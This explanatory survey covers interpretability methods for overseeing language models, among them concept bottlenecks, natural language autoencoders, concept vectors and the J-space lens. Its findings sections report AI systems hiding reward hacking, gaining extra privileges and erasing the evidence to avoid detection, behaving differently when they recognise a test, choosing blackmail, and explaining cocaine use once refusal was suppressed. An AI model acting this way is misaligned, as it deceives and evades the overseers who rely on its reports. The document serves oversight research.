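The test model was a small sentence encoder with six layers. In the main version, 100 concept scores replaced activations of 384 numbers just before the last layer. With a new classifier trained on the model's output, accuracy on three datasets stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the original. With the old classifier, accuracy fell by up to about 3 points.

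Bidusa and Markovitch also tried an intervention for a hypothetical user who wants restaurant recommendations and doesn't care about cost. When they turned down the "Economy" score, the model changed its classification of some reviews from negative to positive, including one that found the food acceptable but the place "very expensive". They offer this as a short proof of concept with a handful of examples, so it is unclear how often the edit also flipped reviews that had nothing to do with price.

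### A channel for everything without a name

A hundred concepts may be enough to sort reviews but are unlikely to be enough to write one, because the next word depends on grammar, spelling, names and many other details that no list includes. A strict bottleneck would force the model to write without those details.

*Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design* (Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) dealt with this by adding a second channel. Its models generate proteins, which are chains of amino acids, much as a language model generates words. One channel carries 718 named concepts, such as how strongly a protein repels water, and the other carries any other information the model uses. A single linear layer combines the two channels and scores each amino acid, so a biologist can see from the layer's weights which concepts favour a given amino acid.

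The second channel could duplicate the named concepts, and editing a concept would then change little. Ismail and colleagues therefore added a loss that pushes the two channels to carry different information, though they note that it does not guarantee this. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters.

Proteins are well suited to named concepts because standard software can compute many of their properties directly from the chain of amino acids, and biologists agree on what those properties mean. English has no comparable set of properties. Two of the paper's researchers, Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and Julius Adebayo, later worked on the model that applied the same design to ordinary text, which first required a list of concepts.

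### Steerling-8B and its library of 33,732 concepts

Steerling-8B, the Guide Labs model, has 8 billion parameters. The evidence on how well its parts work is the company's own.

The company built the concept list with a pipeline it calls Atlas. Madsen and colleagues split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages, mostly a few sentences long. A language model gave each passage around 10 to 15 free-form tags. For example, a passage about the odds of finding a rare Pokémon received tags such as "gaming", "shiny-mechanics", "how-to" and "neutral".

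This produced about 14 million different tags, many of them near-synonyms. The researchers grouped them into 80,000 clusters by meaning, discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters, and had a language model write a name and a one-sentence description for each of the rest. After merging duplicates and adding a few short lists of their own, they had 33,732 labels. They then trained a smaller model to assign these labels and ran it on the whole training corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens.

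A language model wrote the names, so they might sound sensible without matching anything people recognise. Madsen and colleagues tested this with a small human study. For each concept they listed the words that are unusually frequent in passages carrying its label. The measure is the lift,

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

where P(w) is how often the word w occurs overall and P(w | c) how often it occurs in passages with concept c. If "ledger" makes up 0.2% of the words in accounting passages and 0.001% of all words, its lift is 200.

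Nine people looked at such word lists for 100 concepts, without the names. They judged the words to form a recognisable concept 55% of the time and to be incoherent 17% of the time. In a second round, people rated how well various names fitted the words for 34 concepts, on a scale from 1 to 5. The Atlas names averaged 3.98, names written by other participants 3.50, and the names of related but different concepts 2.72 or less.

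So the names seem at least as good as those a person would write, although 34 concepts are a tiny sample of the library. The study also compares the names with words in labelled text. Whether Steerling-8B's internal variables match the names is a separate question that depends on training.

The library's composition also matters for oversight. About 33,600 labels describe subject matter, and science accounts for 38% of the library because the training corpus contains so much science. Around 80 labels describe tone, 38 mark references to demographic groups, and only 8 concern topics relevant to alignment.

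The more than 33,000 concepts in the library all describe passages of text. A label for the German language would apply to a passage about German, but not necessarily to one written by a German speaker who never mentions the language. The library could therefore lack a label for the applicant's first language, and it may also lack one for a model's recognition that a test scenario is staged.

Two networks trained from different random starts can perform equally well with quite different internals, so an explanation found by translating one network's internals after training may not hold for the other. Madsen and colleagues argue that a fixed library of shared concepts has the advantage of giving every newly trained model the same interface. Developers monitoring a particular label would not have to find it again in the next version.

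### Known concepts, unknown concepts and the residual

Most of Steerling-8B is a fairly standard stack of transformer layers. The company put the concept module between the last of these layers and the output layer, which scores the possible words.

The module receives the final activation h. A small network called the known head gives each named concept a score kᵢ between 0 and 1, and each concept also has a learned vector Kᵢ. Multiplying the scores by the vectors and adding up the results gives the known part of the activation. An unknown head does the same with a much larger set of concepts that have no names, using scores uⱼ and vectors Uⱼ. Whatever remains is the residual ε:

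k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ

û = Σ uⱼUⱼ

ε = h − k̂ − û

The output layer then receives the sum, k̂ + û + ε. Since its calculation is linear, the score, or logit, of a possible next token y splits into separate contributions:

ℓ_y = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Suppose the chatbot is explaining the mistake in "since six years" and the next word might be "German". These numbers are invented:

| Part of the activation | Calculation | Contribution to "German" |
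|---|---|---|
| Known concept: German language | 0.9 × 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Known concept: accounting | 0.2 × (−1.0) | −0.2 |
| Unknown concepts | | 0.5 |
| Residual | | 0.3 |
| Logit | | 2.4 |

An overseer can see that the model is likely to write "German" mainly because of the first concept. Suppressing that concept lowers the word's logit by 1.8, to 0.6. This makes "German" about six times less likely relative to a word whose logit stays the same, since e^1.8 is roughly 6.

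Madsen and colleagues stress that this breakdown is exact. It is exact because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts miss, so the three parts always add up to the original h. This would hold even if the concept vectors were filled with random numbers, though the residual would be larger, so exactness doesn't show that the concepts capture much of h. In normal use, the output layer receives the same activation it would have received without the module, so the module blocks nothing.

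Steerling-8B therefore has no bottleneck in the stricter sense of a layer that all information must pass through in named form. It has a named channel, a large unnamed one and a residual channel. The company warns that if the residual channel carries most of the information, the breakdown into channels becomes "algebraically exact but practically vacuous".

Its measure of success, "concept contribution", covers only part of this. It is the share of the logit that comes from known and unknown concepts together, ignoring signs. In the example, it is (1.6 + 0.5) / (1.6 + 0.5 + 0.3), or 88%. A model could score just as high if nearly all of the contribution came from unknown concepts, which would leave an overseer little to read.

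### How training gives the names their meaning

If the arithmetic works for any set of vectors, the usefulness of the breakdown depends on training. Steerling-8B's training objective adds three terms to the ordinary prediction loss.

The concept loss compares the known head's scores with the Atlas labels. A label applies to a whole passage and doesn't show which words express the concept. The loss therefore uses the probability that the concept occurs at least once in the passage,

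1 − Π(1 − kₜ)

where kₜ is the concept's score at token t. Scores of 0.5 at two tokens and zero everywhere else give 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The gradient of this loss also reaches the transformer layers underneath, so it shapes the model's own representations as well as the readout.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown head to output the part of h that the correct known concepts leave out. If h = (2, 5, 1) and the correct known concepts add up to (1.2, 0, 1.6), the unknown head's target is (0.8, 5, −0.6). The closer its output is to this target, the smaller the residual. An independence loss penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts, for the same reason Ismail and colleagues wanted their two channels to differ.

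Madsen and colleagues also randomly drop the residual during training, which discourages the model from depending on it. Early in training, they replace the known head's scores with the correct labels. They reduce this help over time because the model will have to rely on its own scores when it is in use.

All this makes it more likely that the variable named "accounting" tracks accounting, but it doesn't limit how much the model relies on the unknown concepts. That seems deliberate, because the model has to write fluent text and 33,732 labels can't specify a sentence.

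### Where the breakdown stops

The concept module explains only the last step of the computation. It shows, for example, that the score for "German language" was 0.9 and how that score affected the next word. It doesn't show why the transformer layers underneath produced that score, and those layers are as opaque as those of any other language model.

Information also flows from earlier words to later ones in those layers, below the concept module. A plan could pass from sentence to sentence this way and not appear as a named concept until it affected the choice of a word. Madsen and colleagues say that their guarantee covers specific questions about an output and does not make the whole model understandable.

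Steerling-8B offers two other kinds of explanation that partly help. First, researchers can estimate how much a word in the prompt mattered by tracing how the output's score changes as the word goes from hidden to visible. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, trained to fill in randomly hidden tokens, so a hidden word is a familiar input and a natural baseline, which a standard model lacks. Second, the system can retrieve training passages that resemble what it wrote, though the company does not claim that these passages caused the output.

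### Steering Steerling-8B

Deleting the line for "German language" from the table would remove only the concept's direct contribution. The transformer layers could still use the concept and might express it through other concepts, so Madsen and colleagues intervene in two places to suppress a concept.

First, they subtract a multiple of the concept's vector from the activations, from a chosen layer onwards. Second, they lower the final scores of words that the concept favours:

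ℓ_v → ℓ_v − s·max(0, W_v·e)

where e is the concept's vector scaled to length 1 and s sets the strength. The maximum with zero matters because a concept also makes some words less likely. In the example, "accounting" contributes −0.2 to "German", so simply subtracting it would raise the logit from 2.4 to 2.6. When the company tried plain subtraction on a concept for academic publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely.

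Amplifying a concept in Steerling-8B means adding its vector to the activations, with a strength adjusted so that every concept can shift its most affected word by the same amount. People have steered ordinary language models this way for years, but they first had to estimate the vector from the finished model's activations. In Steerling-8B the vector is one of the model's parameters, which removes one source of error, although the model may also represent the same idea among its unknown concepts.

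### Fixing the place of a few concepts

Atlas required 1.5 trillion labeled tokens. Someone who mainly worries about a few dangerous concepts might accept a mostly unreadable model, as long as those concepts are in a known place. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) proposes a way to put chosen concepts in known places using very few labels.

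Their 2026 follow-up post, *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, uses the Golden Gate Bridge as an example to explain the motivation. Researchers can search a trained model for directions related to the bridge and suppress the ones they find, but they can't easily tell whether they have found them all. Fraser and Wielopolski would instead reserve a direction for the concept before training and encourage the model to represent the concept there.

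They tested the idea on colours. A tiny network takes the red, green and blue values of a colour, compresses them into four or five numbers, and tries to rebuild the colour from those numbers. "Red" stands in for the dangerous concept.

The network scales each compressed activation z to length 1, so that only its direction counts. For examples with the label "red", an extra loss term pulls the activation towards a fixed direction v:

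1 − z·v

With v = (1, 0, 0, 0), an activation of (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) would have a loss of 0.4, and one lying exactly along v would have a loss of zero. Another term stops the colours from bunching together by penalising each pair of activations by their similarity raised to the hundredth power. The penalty is 0.37 for a pair with a similarity of 0.99 and almost zero for a pair with a similarity of 0.9.

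On average, about 83 of the 96,064 training samples (0.09%) carried the label "red". The labels were also deliberately unreliable, and even pure red received one just 8% of the time. But the labels were less scarce than the 0.09% figure suggests, because the samples were repeated draws from a grid of 512 colours. According to the paper's appendix, the network therefore encountered each colour nearly 200 times.

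### What happened to red, and to cyan

Fraser and Wielopolski tried two interventions. Suppression removes the part of an activation that points towards red while the network runs, and can be switched off again. Deletion permanently sets to zero the weights that write and read the red dimension. The table gives the increase in squared error when the network rebuilds a colour:

| Colour | Anchored network, red suppressed | Anchored network, red deleted | Isolated network, red suppressed | Isolated network, red deleted |
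|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Suppressing red worked in the simple anchored network. The error on red was 0.28, close to the 0.25 expected if the network had no information about red and produced a middle grey instead, which suggests that little of the concept survived. Related colours such as orange got somewhat worse, with the error rising roughly as the square of their similarity to red.

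Deletion failed in the same network because it destroyed cyan along with red. The anchor had pulled red to one end of the dimension but left the other end free, and the network used that end for cyan, red's opposite. Suppression had spared cyan because it acts only on activations that point towards red.

To fix this, Fraser and Wielopolski trained what they call an isolated network. Early in training, extra loss terms pushed every colour away from the reserved dimension. Later these terms weakened, and the anchor pulled red into the empty dimension. Deletion then raised the error for red to 0.34, about what a random colour would produce, and left cyan intact.

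The table shows the best cases, because the researchers trained 60 networks for each design and selected one whose errors tracked similarity to red especially closely. They measured this with R², which is 1 when similarity to red accounts for all the variation in the errors. In the selected isolated network, R² was 0.98 after deletion. Across runs, it averaged 0.86 after deletion, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and 0.95 after suppression, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Training 60 copies of a large language model to find one from which a concept can be cleanly deleted would be impractical.

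Fraser and Wielopolski could not find fixed weights that worked for the loss terms, so they adjusted the schedules by hand while watching how the model arranged the colours. They warn that deleting a concept might leave traces that an attacker could use to recover it.

A common objection is that using interpretability in training teaches a model to hide its thoughts. The follow-up post replies that anchoring never penalises the network for representing red, and only encourages it to do so in a particular place. That seems right for the procedure tested, in which suppression and deletion come after training. If developers kept training a model while suppressing a concept that was useful for the task, the loss would favour representing that concept somewhere else.

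No one has yet tried the method on a transformer, and the post calls this the most pressing next step. In a colour network, all the information must pass through one narrow layer, but in a language model, later layers could recover a deleted concept from the activations at earlier words or from the words in the prompt that mention it.

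## Leaving the model unconstrained and translating its activations

Tethers, concept bottlenecks and anchored concepts all require developers to train a model differently. Developers can instead train the model for whatever works best and then build a separate tool to read it.

Leaving the model unaltered preserves its performance, and the only overhead is the reader. Developers can also apply this approach to existing models, including ones that nobody designed to be readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that a reader built for one version of a model transfers well to versions fine-tuned from it, though they did not study this carefully.

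Another argument for leaving the model unconstrained is that training for readability can reward a model for representing things in a way that looks harmless, or for discarding whatever the reader can't convey, as happened in Dingeto's experiment. A reader that plays no part in the model's training creates no such pressure. But developers can reintroduce it by retraining every version whose translations look suspicious, because this selects for innocent-looking translations even though no gradient passes through the reader.

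### How a natural language autoencoder learns

A natural language autoencoder starts from three copies of one language model: the frozen target model, the verbalizer, which describes the target's activations, and the reconstructor, which rebuilds them from the descriptions. In training, a description counts as good if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it, because nobody knows the correct description to compare it with.

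For the activation at "years" in the cover letter, the procedure is:

1. The target model processes the letter. The software saves the activation at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and scales it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the software replaces that token's usual list of numbers with a scaled-up copy of the activation. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, at most about 500 tokens in total.
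3. The reconstructor reads only this text. It has just the layers up to the one the activation came from, plus a final linear step that produces the estimate ĥ.

The loss is the average squared distance between h and ĥ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report it as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average produced an error of 0.8 and the autoencoder an error of 0.24, the fraction would be 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7.

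Before it is trained on activations, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never encountered a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features that a language model must be "thinking about" at each cut. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This brought the variance explained to about 0.3–0.4. The summaries are one model's guesses about another's internal processing, and the researchers concede that they introduce unknown biases.

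Both translators then train together. The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer outputs discrete words, so it learns by reinforcement learning, as Bricman expected a text tether might have to. In the versions for openly available models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation. Suppose "job application by a German speaker" gives a reconstruction error of 0.2, "job application" 0.4 and "advice on accounting rules" 0.6. The average is 0.4, so training makes the first description more likely and the last one less likely. A further penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, discourages the verbalizer from moving too far from its earlier way of writing.

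This stage raised the variance explained to between 0.6 and 0.8. The increase was roughly linear in the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain took more steps than the last. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, raising the variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

### The same round trip with a frozen model

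With T as the verbalizer, B as the reconstructor and θ as the weights of the model under study, the two objectives are:

| Method | What training minimises | What training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | ‖h − B(T(h))‖² | T and B |
| Representational tether | L_task + α‖h − B(T(h))‖² + β·F(T(h)) | θ, T and B |

Dingeto also freezes θ in the autoencoder's objective but uses cosine similarity, which is equivalent when both activations have length 1.

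Since the autoencoder can't change h, it can't cause the erasure that Dingeto saw. The target model's later layers also receive h instead of ĥ, so if the autoencoder explains 70% of the variance, the model can still use the other 30%.

The autoencoder's link to human language is also weaker than a tether's, since its training doesn't compare the text with a fixed human reference. The warm start and the penalty for drifting keep the text readable, but the reconstruction loss doesn't reward English over other text. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough training would probably make the text unreadable even with these safeguards, although they haven't seen it happen.

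### Editing a rhyme

A description might be good enough to rebuild an activation and still have little to do with what the model does next. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The autoencoder's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit.

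The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original text z and the edited text z′ through the reconstructor and added the difference to the target model's activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖·Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = B(z′) − B(z)

When α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

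The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt hinted that even numbers would be rewarded, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Steering with a random vector had less effect. This is better evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses, although the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

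Fraser-Taliante and colleagues also tried replacing the whole activation at the line break with the one rebuilt from the edited text, which is close to Bricman's overwriting. This did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. It did change the rhyme in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. They suspect that Opus 4.6 may keep the plan at another layer or spread it over several tokens, a difficulty that Bricman's bottleneck was supposed to remove.

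### Finding the cause of strange behaviour

The most convincing case involved a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the model replied and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a reply in a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would later use and almost never mentioned others.

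The autoencoder's output led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They could check this without relying on the autoencoder, so they searched the training data and found such examples. A probe for "Russian speaker" might have found the same thing, but only if someone had thought to build it.

In another case, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate method that traces causes through the network supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the final answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model noticed the mismatch, but they do not think it planned to deceive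 anyone.

Anthropic has continued to use the method in pre-release audits. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The autoencoder described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

The test-awareness figures for Claude come from a fairly crude measure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of them referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never said it suspected a test.

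The researchers then tried to change the model's suspicion. Adding a steering vector for "being tested" raised the measured rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on every one, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

These results are better evidence for comparisons between tests than for any particular percentage. On a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed suspicion less often than the model's own writing did. The researchers attribute this to sampling only 50 tokens out of several thousand, which can easily miss the passage that matters. An overseer who samples activations this way could overlook a suspicion that the model had openly written down.

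### The auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions help an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. They used a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in a reward model, the program that scores answers during training. The researchers had first trained Haiku on invented research about 52 such flaws, then trained it to exploit 47 of them while hiding that it was doing so. One of its habits was adding chocolate to recipes. An AI auditor succeeded if it identified the motive behind the odd behaviours.

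According to Anthropic, auditors with an autoencoder but no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Without the autoencoder, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder improved results on a hard task, but auditors who used it still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

The autoencoder's own training text contained nothing about the invented research. However, both translators began as copies of the altered Haiku 3.5, so a mention of the flaws could have come from either the activation or the verbalizer's own weights. The result also depended on the layer, since explanations from an autoencoder trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. Auditors who could search the text used in the first stage of training found the invented research almost immediately, and the autoencoder did not help them.

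### Invented details

The developers mainly warn that the descriptions can be false. In the rhyme experiment, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another, produced for a passage about Korean historical records, named a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention. A reader can catch such errors by checking the input, but has no comparable way to catch a false claim about the model's reasoning.

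Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer's claims about a text's general theme were true more often than its claims about details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. They advise reading for themes and confirming important findings another way. Because the verbalizer is a capable language model, it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Later tests, including those in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), give further reason to doubt individual claims.

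With more training, the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat and the writing got worse. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, every measure improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions became less informative about a book's historical period and about how the model had solved maths problems, even as reconstruction kept improving. This is probably because the text that best rebuilds an activation isn't always the text an auditor needs. Repeating the input word for word could also give a good reconstruction.

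When the researchers gave the verbalizer activations from many layers and earlier positions, and briefly rewarded true claims at the end of training, most of their measures improved. But rewarding true claims throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead changed the reconstruction target to the whole range of activations that would fit a description, which slowed the growth of invented claims.

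### Probes and concept vectors

Each activation's description is about 500 tokens long, so translating every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens of text. Researchers who already know which concept worries them can instead use a concept vector, the direction in activation space that represents that concept, with a tiny fraction of the compute.

*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) lists five ways to compute a concept's direction. The simplest is to subtract one average activation from another. If activations average (2, 4, 3) on letters by German speakers and (1.4, 4, 2.2) on other letters, the difference is (0.6, 0, 0.8), which is the "German speaker" direction from the earlier example.

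Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, used a more elaborate method, which they later published in *Science* under another title. They fit a flexible classifier f to labelled activations at each layer and measure which small changes to an activation would most alter the classifier's output:

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(hᵢ)∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

Each gradient ∇f points in the direction that raises the classifier's output fastest. The concept vector is the top eigenvector of M, which is roughly the direction these gradients share most strongly. To detect a concept, the method projects each layer's activation onto that layer's concept vector and trains a final classifier on the projections. To steer the model, it adds a multiple of the vector at every layer.

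According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, the February 2026 *Science* paper covered 512 concepts in five classes, including fears, moods and locations. Finding a concept required less than a minute on one processor and fewer than 500 training samples. The researchers could not test closed models such as Claude. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, one of the researchers, told MIT News that language models contain these concepts but do not actively expose all of them.

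On one benchmark of fabricated answers, the detector reached 93.8% accuracy using the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, reached 65.2% when asked to judge the same material. The comparison favours the detector, which was trained on labelled examples from that benchmark, while GPT-4o had only a prompt. Ordinary logistic regression on the same activations reached 93.5%, so most of the advantage seems to come from access to labels and activations rather than the elaborate method. On another benchmark, the detector led GPT-4o by only 1.5 points, well within the margin of error.

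A vector that steers well may also be a poor monitor. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compared several kinds of steering direction on 11 detection tasks and found that those learned by one fine-tuning method were unreliable, while those from Beaglehole and colleagues' method worked well. Concept vectors also create a security risk, because anyone who can edit a model's activations can use them. Beaglehole and colleagues turned down the concept of refusal in a model, which then explained how to use cocaine.

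### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

An autoencoder has to translate a whole activation, much of which may have no natural expression in English. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that one small part of the activation is already organised around words, and that this part is unusually important for reasoning.

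The researchers used a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measured how a small change in an activation h at token t alters the final-layer activation at that token and later ones. They then averaged over tokens and over a thousand texts:

J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t], with t′ ≥ t

Multiplying h by J and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Averaging separates the activation's general tendency to make a word more likely from effects specific to one sentence. These words may never appear in the output, unlike a written chain of thought, which an overseer can read directly.

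For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that required a similar unstated step, such swaps produced the expected answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

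Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the part of an activation that a small number of these word directions can reproduce. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance. In another set of reasoning prompts, they split the representation of each unstated concept into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer 61% of the time, and swapping the much larger remainder changed it 28% of the time. When they swapped the remainder while holding the J-space fixed, the answer changed 6% of the time.

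If less than a tenth of the variance can determine the answer, an autoencoder's description that explains 70% of the variance could still omit the part an overseer most needs. A tether's adequacy term would have the same weakness, because it also measures squared error without regard to what the model uses.

### What the words leave out

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when researchers removed the most active contents of Claude's J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled facts, but its multi-step reasoning almost disappeared. Much of what a model does therefore seems to bypass the J-space. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

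The same could happen with the cover letter. A chatbot might correct "since six years" using what it has learned about German speakers' mistakes, while the word "German" in the J-space has no effect on the correction. An overseer reading the lens would then learn little about how the chatbot corrected the phrase.

The lens can also show only concepts that fit in one token, and it doesn't show how those concepts relate to each other. For example, "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, appears as two separate words. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, has independently replicated some of the findings on an openly available model.

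The lens has nonetheless produced stronger evidence about test awareness than a description alone could. In a staged blackmail scenario, the J-space of Sonnet 4.5 contained "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. The model never chose blackmail in the unmodified test, but it sometimes did when the researchers suppressed these and related words. This suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test, though the intervention may have disturbed other things too.

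Gurnee and colleagues then applied their findings by training Haiku 4.5 on what it should write if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. They did not train it on the task itself. On a test in which an AI agent had fabricated a software bug, the average dishonesty score of the model's progress reports fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody asked it to reflect. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more active in the J-space, and suppressing such words raised the score to 0.22. This method changes the model rather than leaving it alone, and the results support Bricman's premise that training on human-readable text can change the concepts a model works with.

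## Extracting a model's knowledge once instead of overseeing its use

Tethers, concept bottlenecks and natural language autoencoders are useful for overseeing a model that will be deployed. Microscope AI removes the need for that oversight by never deploying the model. Researchers train a model to predict a body of data and study what it has learned. People then decide what to do with that knowledge.

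*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* explains the idea with Google Translate. Most people use the system to get a translation, say from German to English. A microscope would instead give a linguist access to everything the network had learned about the two languages. In the cover-letter case, a chatbot corrects "since six years" for one applicant, while a microscope would produce a general account of how German speakers misuse English tenses, which a teacher could use in class.

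The safety argument is that a model with no role in the world can't take a harmful action in it. Olah complains that people who worry about AI agents have nonetheless accepted that someone has to build them. (He doesn't claim sole credit for the alternative. Nick Cammarata coined the name, and Olah says that Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen deeply influenced the idea.)

In the fuller version of the proposal, researchers would also inspect the model during training to make sure that it only predicts and does not optimise, meaning search for whatever best achieves some goal. A model that optimised might come to deceive the people studying it. But prediction may itself require optimisation. To predict a strong chess player's next move, for example, a model probably has to work out which moves are good, which is a kind of optimisation.

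This approach also depends on how much of a network people can read. Olah thinks that with enough effort, researchers could turn a network into something like source code, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel but still understandable. He expects concepts to get clearer as models approach human ability, then become alien as models surpass it.

### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

The best worked example comes from chess. AlphaZero never saw a human game, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, published in 2022, reports that many human chess concepts can be read from its network. A strong player's deeper layers may share less with human concepts. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different model that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre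 with up to 85% accuracy, and its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. The deeper layers may contain unfamiliar concepts, or they may mostly encode which move to play.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the journal version of their 2023 preprint, set out to find the unfamiliar ones. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In any position, the search produces a line of play that the program prefers and others that it rejects. The researchers looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separates the two:

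minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every step t

zₜ⁺ is the activation after t moves of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ is the activation at the same point in a rejected line. The term ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimising it leaves most of them at zero. For example, if the preferred activation is (3, 1) and the rejected one is (1, 1), their dot products with v = (1, 0) are 3 and 1, so this v meets the condition. A v of all zeros would also meet the condition as written, so a working version needs some margin between the two sides. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

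This procedure uses no human labels. To find concepts that AlphaZero learned late in training, the researchers used positions where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They also focused on two late layers, where activations from AlphaZero's games varied along more independent directions than activations from grandmasters' games. In one of these layers, the counts were 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters'.

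Most of the directions were useless for teaching, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether another program could learn the concept. For each concept, they collected example positions and looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of them, a requirement that eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then trained the earlier version on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. It learned faster from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

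The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept's direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and again from those in human games. They kept a concept only if the reconstruction from AlphaZero's games was always better, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. A concept that people understand but rarely get to play might also pass the novelty filter, so "novel" here means something like "absent from human games".

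### Teaching the grandmasters

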